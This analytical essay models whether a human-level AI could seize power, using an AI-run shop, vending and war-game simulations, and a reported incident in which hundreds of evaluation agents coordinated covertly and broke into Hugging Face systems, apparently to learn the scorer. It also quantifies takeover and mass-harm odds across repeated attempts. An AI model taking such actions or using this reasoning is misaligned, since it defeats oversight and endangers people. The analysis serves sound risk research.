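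In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco and gave an AI called Luna $100,000 to run it. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. But etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that a little over $60,000 remained after five months, with about $20,000 in revenue and about the same amount spent on the AI. One of the two publications probably confused the money lost with the money remaining.

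Either way, the shop was not profitable, but that is common for a new shop, and nobody ran a similar one with a human manager for comparison. Luna's mistakes are more informative. It priced a $25 book at $48, approved every request for time off even when that left nobody to open the shop, and lost track of the attendance policy it had written. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own policy. A manager can't adapt without noticing that a policy has stopped working, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, regards failure to act without a prompt as a persistent weakness of AI agents.

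Petersson is optimistic overall, and told Fortune (2026), a year after the first experiments, that he didn't think humans could do much better. Andon Labs helped with permits, reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal, although Fortune describes the shops as having no human decision-makers.

Simulated shops give cleaner numbers. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The main score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports results of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Opus 4.6. In a later version, three models competed and could email one another under false names. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according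 to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon charged less than that itself.

The simulation mostly tests whether a model can apply ordinary business knowledge consistently for a very long time. The real shop requires more adaptation because its designers don't control what happens, and the results there are much worse.

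### Diplomacy, war games and forecasts

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics, because its seven players negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nobody can enforce a promise. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. But Cicero had trained on over 125,000 earlier games, about 40,000 of them with the players' messages. Its success shows what AI can do with many examples, but it is very weak evidence about first attempts.

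Crisis war games can show how language models are inclined to act but not how good their choices are, because nobody knows which choices would have succeeded in a real crisis. Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional clash between the United States and China, and compared their choices with those of language models. The choices were broadly similar, though the models could be more aggressive. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, from early 2026, three leading models played 21 nuclear crises against one another, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them.

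Forecasting matters for choosing when to launch, and it has a clear measure of success. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which people and models assign probabilities to events that have not happened yet. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, and 0.101 for the best model. It projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026.

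An AI trained on recorded history can recall base rates, and much of good forecasting is starting from the right one. It should therefore be good at estimating how often coups succeed in countries like the one it is assessing. No published dataset would help it much in predicting whether a certain regiment will leave its barracks on Thursday.

### Open-ended research

The clearest test of adaptation without precedent comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the findings were not public, the agents could not remember them or look them up. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and graphics processors for experiments. The original researchers then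 graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

The human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, but they showed poor judgment. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, based on tests too small to justify it, and neither fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, often for the same reasons that the human reviewers gave later. The agents responded by adding caveats and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

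In terms of the adaptive cycle, the agents acted and got feedback but didn't revise their understanding of the problem. Camuffo's trained founders dropped weak ideas sooner than other founders, whereas these agents dropped promising ideas too soon and then held on to weak ones. They were rather like the mayors in Dörner's simulated town who never checked whether their orders had worked.

The sample is tiny, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had worked on the questions for months, while the agents had six days. No human newcomers took the same test, so it is unknown whether a bright graduate student would have done better in a week. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

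### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to do this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

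Human conspirators would have found it nearly impossible to bring in 700 people without years of acquaintance and a serious risk of betrayal, but the agents did it within days. About 500 agents took no part, however, so systems with much the same training did not all act alike. This weakens the assumption that a conspiracy of copies would succeed or fail together. The attack also did not stay secret for long. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended, and by 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

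The incident is good evidence that agents can organise themselves in a situation their designers did not foresee. It is weaker evidence about war or politics, because people have written a great deal about computer security and a program can test an idea on a computer in seconds. An officer sounding out his colleagues can't get feedback as quickly or privately.

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to use. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products, did so 48% of the time, and that Astra never did. The test measures whether a model stays within its instructions, so we can't infer from Astra's result what it could do for someone who instructed it to attack.

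## Whether matching human success rates would be enough for danger

An AI exactly as good as human first-timers would win about half of the coups it launched against the kinds of government that plotters usually attack. On the matching view, this could already make it dangerous, because it might make more attempts than people can, including attempts with worse odds. On the exceeding view, it would almost certainly fail to take over the world, because no group of people has ever done so and each failure would put the defenders on guard. Much of this disagreement is about what happens after a failed attempt, which a success rate for single attempts doesn't measure.

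### The case for the matching view

A gifted human plotter usually gets one attempt, or a second if he survives the first. A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it, and in Cotra's story copies of one model do much of the world's research before they turn on their owners. Copies could also reject bad plans with little risk of exposure, because a dropped plan leaves behind only records that somebody might read, and no people who might talk.

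An AI that judged plans only as well as a colonel would gain from examining more of them, but only up to a point. In the example of 1,000 plots, plotters who mistake just 5% of the bad plans for good ones still choose a bad plan 36% of the time, and examining more plans would not lower that share.

An AI could also accept a lower chance of success if it had little to lose, for example because it expected its developer to replace it within months. If it would lose a tenth as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it would try to seize power once its chance of success exceeded about 9%. All this assumes that the AI wants something that seizing power would bring. Cotra argues that this is likely under present training methods, but many researchers disagree.

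### What repeated attempts add

Suppose an AI gets 20 tries, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. So an attacker with poor odds on each try would probably still win if two assumptions hold. The tries must be independent, meaning one failure is no evidence about the next try, and a failure must leave the attacker as strong and the defenders as unprepared as before.

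The second assumption is easy to relax. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failure ends all further attempts, for example because the defenders delete every copy of the model. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails and survives with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and is then back where it started. Its total chance of success *T* is therefore

*T* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*T*

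which gives

*T* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

If *p* is 10% and *d* is 50%, the total is 0.1 / 0.55, or 18%, so the extra tries less than double the attacker's chance. The table gives the total for other values.

| Chance of success per attempt | 5% risk that a failure is final | 50% risk | 90% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% | 11% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% | 53% |

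Surviving failure can help an attacker as much as skill. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt, and a 50% risk that each failure is final, has about an 18% chance of eventually succeeding. Raising the chance per attempt to 50% would improve those odds about as much as cutting the risk to 5%. When both numbers are small, the overall chance depends mostly on their ratio. For example, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt and a 1% risk that each failure is final has about an even chance overall.

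For human plotters, *d* is high but below 100%. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, left prison two years later and won the 1998 presidential election. Castro also got out of prison early. Nobody knows what *d* would be for an AI. Deleting a model is much easier than hunting down a guerrilla band if the defenders know where all the copies are.

### Copies that fail alike

The other assumption, independence, is doubtful for copies of one model, which are likely to share blind spots. Suppose the AI's method of seizing power has a 20% chance of being sound, and each attempt with a sound method succeeds half the time. The first attempt still has a 10% chance of success, but twenty attempts together have only a 20% chance, because an unsound method fails every time. After one failure, the next attempt's chance of success falls from 10% to 5.6%.

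An AI could reduce this problem by trying different methods, as the Manhattan Project did when it separated uranium in three ways. Attempts by different companies' models would be more independent than attempts by copies of one model, though the companies train on much of the same text. Good measurements of how often copies fail for the same reason are hard to find. Many of the agents stayed out of the Hugging Face attack, but that doesn't show that their plans would have had different flaws.

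Copies that act alike can be dangerous even if they don't coordinate. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), asks when AI systems would be able to disempower humanity if they tried. One system might manage it alone, or several might coordinate. Many systems might also seek power separately, and people might be unable to deal with them all. For example, an AI might escape from a company in one country and another might escape elsewhere, without either knowing of the other. People may have dealt with the first escape if the second comes six months later, but they may be overwhelmed if both come within days. Carlsmith thinks preventing AIs from communicating would not remove this danger, because a war or a natural disaster could give many of them a reason to act at the same time.

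### What a failure teaches the defenders

Defenders usually learn from an attack, so later attempts may be less likely to succeed. The next table shows how much this matters for an attacker who has a 10% chance of succeeding on the first of 20 tries.

| What happens to the later attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 88% |
| The chance falls to a half of 10%, then a third, then a quarter, and so on | 31% |
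| The method is sound in one case out of five, and then works half of the time | 20% |
| The chance halves after every failure | 19% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of ending all attempts | 18% |
| All copies succeed or fail together | 10% |

With unlimited tries, an attacker whose chance of success falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its first value, and so on, will almost certainly succeed eventually, although it would need more than 500 tries to reach an even chance. If the chance instead halves with every try, the attacker's overall chance of ever succeeding never exceeds 19%.

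Optimists expect defenders to learn quickly from an AI's failed attempt to seize power. The attempt would probably lead to stricter laws, closer monitoring and much more money for safety research. If these defenses improved faster than AI systems did, later attempts would fail too.

Pessimists reply that companies under commercial pressure may draw the wrong lesson and apply a fix that makes misbehaviour rarer without removing its cause, and that what remains will be harder to detect. Cotra, for example, expects that the obvious response to a caught attempt, training the model with a large penalty for it, would make the model more patient and calculating. In the formula, such a fix would leave *d* near zero and raise *p*. Carlsmith adds that one AI's attempt could set off others, because it may confuse the defenders and because other AIs may expect closer scrutiny if it fails.

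The response to the Hugging Face break-in supports both sides a little. OpenAI built a test from it, but development did not stop, and by September the company had a stronger model. The break-in was not a takeover attempt, so the response to one might be far stronger.

### One state and the whole world

Coups are a poor reference class for world takeover partly because plotters take over a working government, with its army, treasury and ministries, and the world has no such government. An attacker would have to win control of several states, or of one strong enough to dominate the rest.

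If an AI needed five successes in a row, each with a 50% chance, it would achieve all five about 3% of the time. Even 50% per step may be generous, because it is the success rate of coups against governments that plotters thought they could beat, and a coup counts as a success if the plotters hold power for a week. If control of each of the nine states with nuclear weapons were a separate step with the same odds, the chance of controlling all nine would be 0.2%.

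The 3% figure assumes that the attacker needs every step, gets one try at each, and has a 50% chance at each regardless of how the others went. With a second try at each of the five steps, its chance rises to 24%, and with a third, to 51%. Success at different steps may also depend on a shared cause, such as the attacker's strength. If half of all attackers are strong and win each step 80% of the time, while the rest are weak and win 20% of the time, the average per step is still 50%, but an attacker wins all five about 16% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps and forgetting that success at one makes success at the next more likely. Sixteenth-century Spaniards often used people from one conquest to help with the next. Conquering a state with the best AI and the most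 advanced weapons might likewise make other states much easier to defeat.

Nobody has ever ruled the world, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds that attempts to do so almost never succeed. Suppose that history contains ten serious bids and all of them failed. If the true success rate were 10%, this would happen 35% of the time, so we couldn't tell from the record whether the rate was 10% or almost zero. However, no single person has ever come close to being able to take over the world. Carlsmith notes that no human today could do it without the cooperation of other humans, and thinks it worth asking how much of our safety comes from people not wanting to take over and how much comes from other obstacles. If it comes mostly from what people want, we would not be safe in the same way from an AI with the same abilities and different aims.

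### Whether the AI also gets only one chance

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare). An important part of their case is that people would have only one chance to get it right.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares the problem to building space probes. NASA designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982 they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software for pointing the antenna, and they never heard from the lander again. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely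 explanation is that fuel vapours leaked during its eleven months in space, which NASA could not fully reproduce on the ground, and exploded when the engine restarted.

Yudkowsky thinks developers are in a similar position, because they can safely test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. An AI that knows it can't win has a reason to behave well that a stronger one would lack. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. In his earlier *AGI Ruin* (2022), he notes that researchers built neural networks with a fragile component for decades before finding a much simpler one that worked better. He expects the first attempt to control a very powerful AI to rely on similarly fragile ideas.

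Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that the final step allows no second try, but disagree about how much people can learn beforehand. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expects them to learn a great deal from trial and error on weaker systems. Carlsmith points out that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in similar enough settings. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, another researcher argues that the risk at each level of capability depends heavily on what people have done with the weaker AIs before it. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people will learn something, but says that NASA had also learned from earlier probes, and not enough to save Mars Observer.

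Yudkowsky's reasoning seems to apply to an AI as well. The AI could not rehearse a takeover on real governments, and it would know how people respond to small provocations but not to a real threat. One reader asked whether we should therefore expect the first takeover attempt to fail. Another replied that both sides in a war have only one shot, and the attacker just has to make fewer mistakes. Yudkowsky's own example supports this reply. He cites the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to prevent defeat in 1940, as a plan that got only one real trial. But the German advance through the Ardennes that year succeeded on its first trial.

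So having only one chance doesn't favour either side. Yudkowsky expects the AI to win because he means a mind far more capable than all of humanity, which could make many mistakes and still win. His argument has little bearing on a human-level AI. With a single chance, such an AI would have roughly human odds of success, so the view that matching human success rates is enough for danger requires it to have more than one chance. The reader who compared the problem to war thinks it would, because he doubts that a failed takeover would prevent later attempts for long.

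### Whether better planning stops helping

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that an AI could be much better than people at strategy. They compare strategy to weather forecasting, where better models help greatly over a few days but hardly at all over months, because small uncertainties grow until no forecast is better than the seasonal average. They think the plans of companies and countries run into the same difficulty, so an AI engineer would have a much larger advantage over a human engineer than an AI chief executive would have over a human one. They also argue that the AI would face people equipped with AI tools for coding, hacking and defence.

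Their evidence is the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. This is weak support, because bright people may prefer medicine. Executives' scores also rose with company size, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85, so intelligence may help with strategy.

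Barak and Edelman claim only that the danger is unlikely, so they do not have to rule out every winning strategy, although one reader objected that an AI needs only one. A more serious problem is that some seizures of power are short. A coup lasts hours or days, well within the range where they expect better thinking to help, and they name hacking and marketing among the fields where AI will surpass people. Their argument is stronger for the years of rule that would follow. It is also dated, since they wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model and treated the limited success of reinforcement learning (training by reward) outside games as a reason for doubt. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks.

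Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A model that matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench would not refute this prediction, because they claim only that AI won't beat trained people by a clear margin.

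If they are right, the exceeding view becomes more reassuring, because no AI would reach the level it requires in politics. But the same unpredictability would limit the defenders. When neither side can foresee much, the outcome depends more on luck and on what each side already controls, and luck most helps an attacker who can try many times.

### An AI that tries too early

Before any AI is able to take over, one may wrongly believe it can. If several AIs with different goals are about equally capable, each has a reason to move before the others, and the one that most overrates its chances is likely to move first. An AI could learn from experience how to influence public opinion, since it would see the results quickly, but it would get hardly any practice at winning a war against humanity.

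The risk depends on how many separate AIs there are. If each has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 23% with five AIs and 64% with twenty. Copies of one model count roughly as one AI, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

A common objection is that training penalizes misplaced confidence, so an AI that misjudged its chances would lose money or fail its tests long before it tried to seize a country. This would make an AI careful about forecasts that someone can check, but the habit may not carry over to a venture that nobody has tried. Human leaders get plenty of practice at judging rivals, yet states that started wars since 1945 have won only about a third of them.

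An AI might also try early without misjudging anything. If it has a 10% chance of success now and expects a stronger rival next year, 10% may be the best chance it will get. Its failure would warn people, but if the rival is also hostile, the warning would help only if people acted on it very quickly.

### Lasting control

An AI that only matched human plotters could help seize a single state, particularly where coups already succeed and the AI has a partner in high office. The record of past coups is a poor guide to its chances in a stable democracy.

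Keeping power might be easier for an AI, or for a ruler who relied on one, than it has been for human plotters. A new ruler with an 80% chance of staying in power each year has an 11% chance of lasting ten years. If machines replaced the soldiers and officials who might turn on him, and his yearly chance rose to 98%, his chance of lasting ten years would be 82%. An AI could therefore match people at seizing power and still gain lasting control more often.

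Taking over the whole world is much harder. An attacker that must complete five steps, each with a 50% chance, has a 3% chance per attempt. If half of its failures were final and it could retry after the rest, its overall chance would be only 6%. With 20 independent attempts it would be 47%, but only if defenders learned nothing from the first 19. To take over the world, an AI at the human level would have to be able to fail many times without losing its copies, or seize one state that could dominate all the others. An AI that had to win on its first attempt would need to be far better than the people it faced.

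### Mass harm

An attack can kill huge numbers of people without giving anyone power, so mass harm is easier to achieve than control. The Tamil Tigers were completely defeated, but their war with the Sri Lankan government killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, by United Nations estimates. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to mass harm if *p* is the chance that an attempt causes it, whether or not the attempt achieves its aim. If this chance is 30% per attempt, the chance of taking control is only 10%, and half of the harmless failures are final, then the total chance of mass harm is 46%, compared with 18% for control. An overconfident AI is dangerous for the same reason. It might do enormous damage before it failed, even if it could not keep its own power stations running afterwards.

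An attacker trying to kill as many people as possible would still find it difficult. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult with several trained scientists, sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it had grown a strain used in animal vaccines, and nobody died. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had wanted. An AI that only matched Aum's scientists would probably fail in similar ways. An AI that matched the best specialists and could advise any group that asked would supply much of the knowledge Aum lacked, though someone would still have to do the laboratory work.
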